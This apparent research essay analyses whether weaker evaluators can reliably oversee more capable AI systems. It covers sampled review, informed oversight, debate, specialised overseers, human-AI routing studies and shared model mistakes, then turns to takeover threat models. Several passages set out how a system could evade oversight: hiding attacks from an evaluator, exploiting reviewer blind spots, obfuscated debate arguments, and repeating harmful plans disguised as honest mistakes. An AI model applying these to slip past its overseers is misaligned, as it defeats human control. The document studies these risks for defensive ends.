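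| Assumptions | Steps per day | Time to review them all | Share one reviewer can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per minute, thorough review | 1,440 | 30 hours | 20% |
| One step per minute, single reading | 1,440 | 15 hours | 40% |
| One step every ten seconds, thorough review | 8,640 | 178 hours | 3% |

These figures may be optimistic because the experts knew that every transcript contained an error and could stop once they were sure they had found it. But an evaluator who only has to approve or reject a day's work may be able to skip routine steps.

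Reading a random sample of steps is a reasonable way to find an agent's bad habits but a poor way to find a single contradiction. A reviewer who reads 20% of the steps has an 89% chance of reading at least one of ten steps that show the same error. But if the reviewer has to compare two steps to see the error, as with the price of lodging, the chance of reading both is only 4%.

### Knowledge and attention

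Hiring more evaluators helps more when they lack attention than when they lack knowledge. Five reviewers could read everything the slower agent does in a day. But if they split the steps at random, two conflicting steps would go to the same reviewer only a fifth of the time, so they would still miss some contradictions. Sharing notes or reading overlapping parts could reduce this problem.

Adding reviewers helps with unfamiliar code only if at least one of them knows what to look for. In the Java experiment, 21% of reviewers found the unchecked number in the first review. Ten reviewers chosen at random from the same group and working independently would have about a 91% chance of finding it. But if a company's ten reviewers all had the same training and none knows about this kind of flaw, their chance may be close to zero. Ten copies of one AI model might have the same problem.

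A system needs some advantage in knowledge or skill to deliberately exploit a reviewer's ignorance of a kind of code. It can benefit from a reviewer's lack of time without any such advantage, because even a system that is worse than the reviewer in every domain could produce more than the reviewer can read. If nobody reads most of its steps, training that relies on the reviewer's approval has little effect on what the system does in them.

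Both weaknesses affect reviews of coding agents, because the transcripts are long and full of code that the reviewer didn't write. A reviewer who reads 20% of the steps and recognizes 21% of the unfamiliar flaws in them would find only about 4% of all such flaws.

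## Can an evaluator protect its weak domains without matching the AI system overall?

An evaluator who is less capable than the AI system in some domain can study it, hire a specialist, ask for the work in a form that is easier to check, or refuse to approve what they can't follow. If measures like these work, the system can be more capable overall and still be unable to exploit the evaluator in the protected domains.

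### An evaluator who knows what the system knows

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has set the strictest standard for evaluators, which he calls informed oversight. The evaluator must work out everything the system knows about how good its proposed action is. This applies in every domain that bears on the judgement, so an evaluator can fail to meet the standard if the system has even a small advantage in one of them.

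In his example, someone wants an AI system to protect a computer network and rewards it whenever no attack seems to have happened. As the system learns about networks during training, it may learn both how to stop attacks and how to keep the evaluator from noticing them. If the evaluator doesn't know how attacks can be hidden, protecting the network and hiding the attacks look the same and earn the same reward. A seemingly trivial gap in the evaluator's knowledge, such as not knowing what one sequence of bits does, could hide an attack as well as if the evaluator hadn't been watching.

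Even an evaluator who is much more intelligent than the system can fall short of this standard. *Informed oversight* (2016) gives the example of a system asked to produce a random string. The system instead picks a random string x, puts 111 in front of it, and runs the result through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The output looks random to everyone except the system. An evaluator who could watch the system's reasoning would notice, but would first need to understand how the system thinks. The evaluator could also demand a provably random method, but that would not help with most other tasks.

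Christiano tried to make the standard precise in *Towards formalizing universality*. No evaluator could meet a standard that required its belief about every question to be more accurate than the system's, because even learning a true fact can make some beliefs less accurate. If a die has landed on 2 and you learn only that the number is even, your estimate of the chance that it is at least 4 rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

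His definition depends instead on whom an onlooker would trust. Let E be the onlooker's expectation, E₁ the evaluator's and E₂ the system's. The evaluator "dominates" the system if, for every quantity X,

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ],

where Φ is any simple fact about E₁ and E₂. Suppose the onlooker learns that the evaluator gives a proof a 90% chance of being correct and the system gives it 30%. If the evaluator dominates the system, the onlooker should also say 90%, because the evaluator has already taken account of anything useful that the system knows. A method of evaluation is universal if it dominates every system it might have to judge, ideally with only slightly more computing power than the system has.

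An evaluator can't meet this standard by ignoring reasoning they don't understand. Suppose training produces a program that recognizes objects in photographs, but nobody knows how it works. The program's past success is a reason to trust it about a new photograph, so the evaluator has to know whatever the program's methods imply about that photograph.

The evaluator could sometimes catch up by studying the same data. If a program makes deductions from a few rules, such as that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he lies, the evaluator can test how well those rules predicted past cases and then follow the deductions. But if the program simulates every atom in a room with Bob in it, the evaluator has to find Bob among the atoms before learning anything about him. Christiano suggested debate and large, structured teams of people as possible universal evaluators, but doubted that the practical versions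 he described would be universal without further ideas.

This standard may be stricter than safety requires, since an evaluator can reject a proposal without knowing everything the system knows about it. Christiano discusses the drawback of doing so in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. If an AI system justifies its design for a particle accelerator with physics that nobody can follow, people can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse it and give up a large range of things the system could have done. He has also argued that "approve only what you understand" is not a clear rule, because every real action has some consequences that nobody foresees.

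How much an evaluator loses by refusing to approve a design it doesn't understand depends on the decision. Physicists can wait years for an accelerator, but a company may feel that it can't wait if its competitors are approving designs they don't understand.

Under a weaker standard, the evaluator needs only some chance of catching bad work. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a penalty that grows as the chance of detection shrinks, a principle of punishment from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. If a system gains r from an action it knows is forbidden, and the evaluator detects the action with probability p, a penalty above r/p makes the action unprofitable. With a 1% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 100 times the gain.

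With large penalties, even rare false alarms can greatly reduce what an honest system earns. If the evaluator also wrongly flags 0.5% of honest work, a penalty of 100 takes away an average of 0.5 for every 1 an honest system earns. The method fails completely against a blind spot, because the chance of detection, p, is then zero and no penalty is large enough.

### Claims that a weak evaluator can check

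For some kinds of work, an evaluator can make the system prove its claim even if the evaluator lacks the system's knowledge. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a man claims they are different colours. She puts them behind her back, secretly decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks him whether she did. She repeats this 20 times. If the balls are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of being right every time is less than one in a million. If he does get every answer right, she can be convinced that the colours differ, even though she still can't see the difference.

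In an interactive proof, a weak verifier tests a prover of unlimited ability by asking questions that the prover can't predict. This method works even for calculations much too long for the verifier to carry out. For example, the formula f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1, has four values: 0, 1, 2 and 6. They add up to 9, but a dishonest prover claims that they add up to 10.

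The verifier asks the prover to keep x as a variable and add up the values over y alone. The true answer is f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 7x + 1. This equals 1 when x is 0 and 8 when x is 1, for a total of 9. To defend a total of 10, the prover has to give a false formula, such as 8x + 1. The verifier then picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 41, but the verifier calculates f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) and gets 36. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier chooses from a million numbers, a false formula passes this check at most one time in a million.

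The verifier could have added up the four values in this two-variable example, but 100 variables give about 10³⁰ values. The verifier would then need only 100 rounds like this one and a single calculation of f at the end. If f is linear in each variable, as it is here, the probability that the verifier accepts a false total is at most 100 in a million.

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, no matter how long it took. The prover has almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted, however far it surpasses the verifier in every domain, so a general capability gap is not enough for exploitation in work of this kind.

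Proof assistants protect evaluators in a similar way. A computer has checked some of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel compares every step of a proof with a fixed set of rules. The kernel can reject a faulty proof from a system that discovers hundreds of interesting theorems, even though the kernel couldn't discover one itself.

A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it seems to mean, because a system could prove something trivial by getting a definition slightly wrong. Reading a statement and its definitions takes much less time than reading a proof of 100 pages, but requires some knowledge of the field. A system that earns rewards for accepted proofs might also find a bug in the kernel, so it is safer to run important proofs through a second checker written by other people.

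The same approach works for software, but it has taken a lot of labor. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Gerwin Klein and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that about 8,700 lines of code at the core of an operating system matched their specification. The proof took about 200,000 lines and some 20 person-years, including work on the tools, and it assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. AI models can now write many proofs, which should greatly reduce the labor, but people still have to decide what the specification should require.

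Much of what people want from AI systems has no such specification. Nobody can write a formal statement of what makes a policy wise, and a proof can't establish that someone carried out a chemistry experiment. A system could also mislead an evaluator with correct proofs, by proving only the results that favour the design it is trying to get approved.

### Debate and arguments that are too long to check

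Debate is meant to extend this kind of checking to work that people can't formalize. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. When one system makes a complicated claim, the other attacks the part it thinks is wrong, and they continue with smaller and smaller parts until the person can settle the disagreement directly. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones and there are six levels, the judge has to check only one of the argument's million basic steps.

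In a debate between two AI systems, each is rewarded for finding weak points in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't need to find them. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a limited judge could settle the same large class of problems that interactive proofs cover. They also tried debate on images of handwritten digits, with an automated judge that saw only six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

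Debate in words has also worked best when the debaters have access to something the judge lacks, as they did in that experiment. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. The judges could see which quotations from the stories were genuine, so they had some facts to rely on.

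The evidence is more mixed when judges have all the material but lack the skill to assess it. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critic clearly improved a weaker judge's accuracy in only three of five pairings.

*Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, 2020) describes a way to win debates dishonestly. The dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains a mistake, without knowing where the mistake is. Its opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake either, so it has nothing to show the judge.

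For example, a computer can quickly tell that a 600-digit number is not prime, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which one to attack. The honest debater could demonstrate the quick test instead, but many questions have no such test.

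No simple rule for the judge solves the problem. If the judge accepts every argument unless someone finds a mistake in it, dishonest debaters can win by making theirs long and confusing. If the judge rejects every long argument that an opponent claims contains a mistake, honest debaters will lose whenever the truth takes a long argument to establish.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new rules for debate between two AI systems in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The prover splits its argument into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each claim a probability without having to locate a mistake. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be correct, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance, which makes the conclusion only 37% likely if the steps are independent. To object, the prover must pick a particular step and argue that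 the estimator's probability for it is wrong.

The three researchers proved that an honest debater can win under these rules with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the conclusion would be 90% likely if each step had a 99.9% chance. So an evaluator who relies on this method may have to do without some correct results that depend on long chains of reasoning.

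Debate is also less useful for knowledge that a system can't put into words. A model might use a pattern from millions of examples to predict that a molecule is toxic, but have no argument that an opponent could attack.

### Specialised overseers

A developer could protect a weak domain by training an AI evaluator for that domain alone. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the AI oversight organisation Transluce, argued for such specialised overseers in 2026. He said that general-purpose chatbots won't be superhuman at oversight until AI systems are superhuman in general, which is too late. But models have improved fastest in areas with the most training data, so a developer with enough data about oversight could train a model to oversee very well without making it good at everything else.

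Steinhardt thinks developers can generate this data because many oversight tasks are hard to do but comparatively easy to check. For example, it may take a long search to find a request that makes a coding assistant insert malware, but it is easier to confirm that the resulting code is malware. Transluce has trained models to search for harmful behaviour this way, with another model judging what they find. The searches have uncovered models that responded angrily to users or reinforced users' delusions.

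His main evidence that a specialist can beat a stronger generalist comes from work on describing what kinds of input activate a given neuron in a language model. Researchers score each description by having another model use it to predict when the neuron will be active, then comparing the prediction with the neuron's actual activity. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, tuned for this task, did better than GPT-4, which is probably about ten times as large.

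The tuned model may have learned to write descriptions that suit the predicting model. Transluce's researchers think this probably happens to some extent, but when they checked examples by hand, the higher-scoring descriptions did seem better.

The more serious objection is that an AI system might try to mislead its overseer, whereas neurons don't try to mislead the model that describes them. Critics replied to Steinhardt that a system could learn to deceive its overseer even if the overseer were superhuman at grading. A beginner-level program learned to beat KataGo, even though KataGo is a specialised evaluator of Go positions. If a developer uses the overseer only for audits and not for training, the system has fewer chances to learn the overseer's weaknesses, but the developer also gets less use out of the overseer.

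Steinhardt hopes that a powerful enough overseer would catch such deception, and that people could verify complicated findings by breaking them into simpler ones. He also expects small specialised overseers to be less likely than leading models to develop unexpected behaviour. The result about neurons can't show whether an overseer would withstand a deceptive system. It also comes from a task with a measurable right answer, whereas evaluators most need help with work where a right answer is hard to produce, such as AI research that might be subtly sabotaged.

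### Combining people and models

An evaluator could instead cover its weak domains by working with a second evaluator whose weak domains are different. Xu and colleagues found that crowd raters and GPT-5-mini made partly different mistakes, but that no practical rule made much use of this. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with tasks closer to the real work of overseeing AI.

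The researchers used 3,957 items from eight datasets. In some, the evaluator had to decide whether an AI assistant was lying or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Others tested reasoning or factual knowledge. They left out datasets on which a model scored above 70%, because people could have added little. They recruited 416 people online and collected 35,613 judgements. For each item, three people answered alone, three with one kind of AI help, and three with another. The most common answer in each group counted as the human answer. The table compares people working alone with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

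| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and people on 62.5%. An ideal router, which always chose a correct answer whenever Sonnet or the people had one, would have been right on 78.0%, 12.7 points more than Sonnet alone.

Some of that gain would be out of reach for any real router, because an ideal router also benefits from lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss is right half the time when the model is wrong, and an ideal router would choose the coin toss in each of those cases. Comparing people with a second model is a more informative test of how much they add. On the held-out test items, an ideal choice between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would have been right 74.9% of the time, while an ideal choice between people and one of the models would have been right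 78.1% or 79.1% of the time, depending on the model. People were slightly less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did in seven of the eight datasets.

The human corrections were concentrated in certain kinds of task. Among household tasks with clearly specified actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. Sonnet was better at recognizing safe tasks. It correctly accepted 15 that people refused, and people correctly accepted 1 that Sonnet refused. In transcripts about insider trading, people correctly cleared 31 honest assistants that Sonnet accused of deception, and Sonnet cleared 2 that people accused. But Sonnet caught 4 deceptive assistants that people missed, and missed none that people caught.

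The routers that Shi and colleagues tested achieved little of this potential gain. Most of the routers compared how confident the people and the model were, and they were tested in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when Shi and colleagues chose the best-performing rule for each combination afterwards, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better. The best rule for Sonnet and unassisted people, applied to all the test items together, gained 0.9 of the roughly 12 points available.

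Confidence failed as a guide because the model was often confidently wrong. On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while all three people gave the right one, and the router broke the tie in favour of Sonnet. One router that combined the confidence of both sides chose Gemini's answer every time, so it missed all 418 available human corrections. Shi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, written rules about where people do better, based on the results of Xu and colleagues. The model used these rules to choose between people's answer and its own for each question. The chosen answers were about a point less accurate on average than the model's own answers alone, although the difference could be chance. Xu and colleagues' findings about human strengths apparently did not carry over to the new tasks.

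AI help made people's judgements less useful as corrections. The researchers adapted two kinds of help that Xu and colleagues had tried. In one, people saw Sonnet's three best answers in random order, with short reasons. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

| Help | Overall human accuracy | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
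|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's three answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Gemini's subtasks | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

People with help corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes, even though correcting mistakes was the main reason to involve people. Overall accuracy hid this problem and made Gemini's help seem worth having. On detailed plans that were unsafe for a robot to carry out, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and to 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

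People chose poorly among Sonnet's alternatives. In the lie-detection dataset, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its answers was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but in the cultural knowledge questions it had already filled in 96% of them.

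Different people took part in each condition, and the researchers can't confirm that they were assigned randomly, so the help may not have caused all of the differences. The assistants had no web search, which may partly explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26 points with Sonnet's answers. The raters were crowd workers, and specialists might have resisted bad advice better.

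Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their judgement before showing them any advice. They also cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. Either approach could preserve the human corrections, but a router would still have to detect when to use them.

### AI evaluators that make the same mistakes

A second AI evaluator costs less than a panel of people, but it helps only if its mistakes differ from the first evaluator's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much different models' mistakes overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the actual figure is 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%,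 their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence.

Researchers had nine models judge other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

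A system that shares an AI judge's misconceptions could win the judge's approval for wrong answers without trying to deceive it. A judge from another developer is safer only if its misconceptions differ from the system's.

Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend continues, a second AI evaluator will offer less protection as models improve. Their study used older models and only multiple-choice questions, but Shi and colleagues also found that models from 2026 made similar mistakes. The correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's mistakes and a model's.

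A small evaluator can also teach a larger model something if the two have different knowledge. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers from models with 1 to 3 billion, across 15 language tasks. They first tuned each small model for its task, which made it 4.1 points more accurate than the large model was at the start. The large model's accuracy rose by 7.4 points on average, from 75.1%, and it gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. After training on the small model's answers, the large model was right on 42.2% of the questions that the small model got right but that a large model trained on the correct answers got wrong.

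### What protection costs

An evaluator can often close a gap in access or attention by paying for better logs or more hours of review. If it lacks knowledge, it can hire a specialist, if one exists, or increasingly get the knowledge from AI models. A gap in skill is harder to close. If the system can express its work as a formal claim, the evaluator needs much less skill to check it, and the main difficulty is writing a good specification. For work that nobody can specify or judge directly, such as a long-term research strategy, an evaluator can use debate or a specialised overseer, but neither has proved reliable against a system that is trying to deceive it. The remaining option is to refuse the work and lose its benefits.

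An evaluator also has to know which domains need protection, and it can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by comparing two of them. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a program, another finds 15, and 10 of the errors are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so if they work independently, the second probably finds about half of all errors. That suggests a total of about 30. Together they found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain.

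The estimate is misleading if the reviewers share a blind spot. Two similar AI models might each find 20 errors, with 19 in common. Their close agreement would suggest a total of about 21 errors and a nearly complete review, even if the program contained another 30 errors of a kind that neither model can detect.

Developers can avoid this problem by planting known errors and counting how many the evaluator misses, and they can repeat this test in every domain where they rely on an evaluator. But they can plant only the kinds of error that someone has already thought of, whereas training can reward a system for any error its evaluator misses.

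## Would an edge in one domain be enough for a catastrophe?

A false approval usually does limited damage. For example, a physics journal published Steve Hsu's faulty paper, and KataGo lost some games of Go. Arguments about catastrophic risk concern far greater harm, such as people permanently losing control over AI systems.

An edge in one domain could lead to a catastrophe if the system used it to gain power that people can't take back, or if a false approval from the evaluator led people to drop the safeguards that would have contained later failures. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why many failures would stay small. A system that doesn't seek power can cause a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't resist when people try to stop it. Nuclear contamination is similar in that it is hard to clean up but isn't trying to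 spread. A system that does seek power would work against the people containing it.

### One opening or several checks

An evaluator has to be reliable in every domain where bad work could do serious harm, because the system can exploit a weakness in any one of them. Suppose there are ten such domains, with a 5% chance in each that the evaluator has an exploitable weakness. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one such weakness is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even though each domain looks fairly safe on its own.

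The full 40% applies only if the system can find the opening. If it picks a domain at random and gets one try, it succeeds 5% of the time. To do better, it has to predict what its evaluator will miss, or training has to find the opening by trial and error.

An edge in one domain may not be enough, because a harmful plan often has to get past people in several domains. Suppose a system with an edge in protein chemistry presents a dangerous experiment as a useful one, and the chemistry reviewer approves it 90% of the time. A funder, a materials supplier, a safety officer and a technician also have to agree. If each of these four independently agrees 30% of the time, the chance that all five people agree is 0.9 × 0.3⁴, or about 0.7%.

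Without the edge in chemistry, the chance of success would be 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so the edge triples the chance but leaves it below 1%. A system that could get past each of the five people 90% of the time would succeed 59% of the time. In this example, a lead in one domain helps far less than a lead in every domain.

Which calculation is more realistic depends on how much the system gains from a single approval. An agent that maintains the software controlling other AI systems might need to get only one change past a reviewer.

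The calculations also assume that the evaluator's weaknesses in different domains are unrelated. If they tend to occur together, the AI system is less likely to find at least one weakness but more likely to get past every check.

| | Independent weaknesses | Partly shared | Entirely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one opening in ten domains | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Approval at all five checks | 0.7% | 12% | 27% |

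The averages are the same in every column. For the ten domains, "partly shared" means that there is a 10% chance that the evaluator is careless everywhere, in which case it has a 50% chance of a weakness in each domain. Otherwise it has no weaknesses. For the five checks, it means that the last four people are all bad at recognising the same fifth of harmful plans. Each of them approves those plans 90% of the time and other harmful plans 15% of the time.

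Goel and colleagues found that AI models tend to make similar mistakes, so a developer who replaced the four people with four AI models might move from the left of the table towards the right. Four checks on a harmful plan may then be little more effective than one.

Repeated attempts help the system in both cases. With a 0.7% chance per attempt, at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds 52% of the time. But people may react to the failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability q of getting the system shut down for good, the chance that the system ever succeeds is

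p / (p + (1 − p)q).

That comes to 1.4% if half of all failures lead to a shutdown, and 42% if one in a hundred does. The higher figure may be more realistic when a failure looks like an honest mistake. A reviewer who rejects a dangerous experiment might assume that the system got the chemistry wrong. The system would still have to vary its plans, because a check that reliably catches one kind of plan will keep catching it.

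### Do losses stay limited when the agent knows more?

People routinely hire experts who know more than they do, without disaster. Some dentists recommend needless treatment, but they don't take everything their patients own. In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a principal pays an agent whose knowledge and actions the principal can't fully see, and the agent may keep an extra benefit called an agency rent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this framework to AI, along with the common law of agency, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses it to describe language-model agents that secretly pursue their own goals.

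In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson draws on this research to criticise Paul Christiano's scenario in which AI systems pursue easily measured proxies, some come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control. Hanson thinks it more plausible that when people get twice as much value from their agents, they also lose about twice as much to agency problems, which would still leave them better off. Economic models typically assume that agents reason perfectly, yet the losses in these models are only modest. Hanson also doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to run the kingdom would be worse off with more capable ones. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be radically different should have to show why.

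A principal can limit losses by declining to hire. If the work is worth V, the pay is w, and the principal expects to lose L through the agent's hidden actions, hiring makes sense only if V − w − L is positive. A principal who estimates L correctly will therefore not lose more through hidden actions, on average, than they gain from the work. But the estimate can include only actions the principal has thought of.

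In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson point out that the vast majority of economic models assume the principal knows everything the agent could do. They give an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A principal who had never imagined such a reaction could not have allowed for it when deciding whether to use the machine.

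Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They found only two after a long search and conversations with specialists in contract theory, though one reader complained that they hadn't described how they searched. If principal-agent models usually pair perfectly rational agents with equally rational principals, the modest losses that Hanson cites are weak evidence about what happens when the agent reasons much better than the principal.

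Hanson replied that critics can call the assumptions of any economic theory unproven. Another reply in the discussion was that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, and that economists would have had good reason to model this if it explained many real failures. That is reasonable evidence about human agents, but a dentist who cheats a patient still has to worry about courts and other dentists, so the patient's knowledge of teeth is only one of several checks.

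Most principal-agent models assume that somebody can enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson find this plausible while AI systems are about as intelligent as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforce it. The assumption fails if institutions are too weak to punish the AI system. They argue that people would promptly stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to an agreement, though a commenter doubted that people would notice so quickly.

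Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't need unusually high rents. AI systems would collect ordinary rents, and the large loss would come later, when they used the influence they had accumulated. Economists wouldn't count that loss as a rent, just as they wouldn't count an employer's death as a rent if an employee bought a gun with their wages and shot them. So a limit on the loss from each job doesn't limit the total loss. For example, if AI systems took 3% of people's remaining wealth every year and kept it, they would hold more than half of the original wealth after 23 years. But they would have to hold on to resources for years, and competition between AI agents, which are easy to copy, might keep their rents much lower.

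Carlier and Davidson suggest that security is a closer comparison than ordinary employment, because guards have sometimes killed the leaders they were protecting. A guard who is armed and standing nearby can take everything from a leader without being a better politician or general. An agent's position can therefore matter more than how far its knowledge exceeds the principal's.

### Which domains would give a system power?

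Carlsmith's definition of "advanced capabilities" tries to pick out systems whose power-seeking would be worth taking seriously. A system has them if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when performed at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. A system can meet this condition without matching people at everything, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together.

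Carlsmith doesn't claim that an edge in one domain is enough for a catastrophe. He deliberately set his bar for capability low enough to include systems that might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. He also doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

The definition compares the system with the best humans, not with its evaluator. A 20-point lead over an evaluator who is weak in protein chemistry wouldn't count unless the system also outperformed the best protein chemists. A system could therefore exploit an evaluator long before it had any ability that would give it much power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) instead uses the condition that a system can do many important tasks at or above human level. This sets a lower standard for each task but requires a wider range of tasks.

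Carlsmith adds two conditions that make a purely narrow system an unlikely threat. The system must make and carry out plans, and its model of the world must represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. He counts AlphaGo as a planner, but it fails the second condition because its model doesn't extend beyond the Go board. A chemistry system whose model left out people and institutions would fail it too. So even a system whose lead is in one domain would need to model a good deal of the rest of the world to be a likely threat.

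The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes closer to the idea of a single decisive domain in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, lists six skills that could help an AI system take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom calls a skill a "superpower" only if the system is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. A system could be better than its evaluator, or even than every individual expert, and still fall far short of that.

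But Bostrom also thinks that one skill could produce others. A system that was very good at AI research could use that skill to build the social skills it lacked. *Superintelligence 5*, on an earlier part of the book, reports a similar argument about different forms of superintelligence. Each would be good at different tasks at first, but any of them could eventually develop the others. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that social manipulation could also lead to other skills, because a sufficiently persuasive system could get human researchers to improve it.

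Members of the reading group disagreed about whether a system that only traded shares could be dangerous. One feared that it could gather trillions of dollars, which its owners might spend on research into more general AI. Another replied that the world would shut down the stock markets before it let one trader become so dominant. The reply is convincing for trading, because the profits exist only as long as other people honour the trades, and trillions of dollars would be hard to hide. It is less convincing for hacking, since a system could steal money and computing power without anyone's approval.

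Turning one skill into another also takes time and resources, which gives people more chances to notice. The exception might be a system that already works in an AI developer's research programme, because improving AI systems is its job and the early steps would look like ordinary work.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether a large gain in intelligence has to bring a large gain in power. Bostrom argues that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity made humans enormously powerful. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. An elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but doesn't control what the mouse does, and Davis suggests that the same might be true of a supercomputer and people.

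*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in different senses, including the ability to perform most human cognitive tasks and a quantity on a single scale. If intelligence is a single quantity, a system that is far ahead in AI research is already far ahead in persuasion and doesn't need to turn one skill into the other. If it consists of separate abilities, Bostrom has to show that one can produce the rest. AI benchmark scores show a strong general factor, but that is compatible with both views.

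### Could a system succeed without deceiving anyone?

The alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022) argues in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* that a powerful enough system could take control without fooling its evaluators, or even thinking about deception. He imagines himself in a political dispute with a few dozen people of well below average intelligence. He would find the one or two officials who decide the matter and talk to them. He could ignore his opponents, who might at best organise a small protest where those officials would never see it.

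Much of the advantage in this example comes from one piece of local knowledge, although the example is meant to illustrate a gap in general intelligence. Someone who knew which official to call could defeat a group of far more intelligent people who didn't.

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that a catastrophe is much less likely if the system isn't thinking about deception. People will try to notice if a system is gaining power. The most obvious reason they would fail is that the system is stopping them from noticing, which requires it to think about what they will notice. People could also ask the system, every five minutes if necessary, whether they would be happy with the results of its plans. A system capable of taking over should be able to answer correctly, so a wrong answer would probably be a lie.

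In response, johnswentworth said that developers don't know how to train a system to report the answer from its own knowledge. A reassuring answer might therefore be unrelated to what the system predicts, and people would deceive themselves by believing it. People may also fail to ask about the effect that matters. If they ask only whether they will be happy with a plan, the true answer could be yes because they will never notice the harm.

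Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, pointed out that a system running on computers that people control has to avoid many simple plans, such as openly asking for more resources, if they would reveal its goals. It would probably avoid them only if it had considered how people would react, or if training had already steered it away from plans that people would react badly to.

This disagreement matters mostly for systems with a very large lead in many domains, although johnswentworth believes his argument applies even to mildly superhuman systems. A system that was ahead only in chemistry could hardly ignore the people who control its power supply. It would need their approval, or at least their inattention, so it would still have to get past the chain of separate checks.

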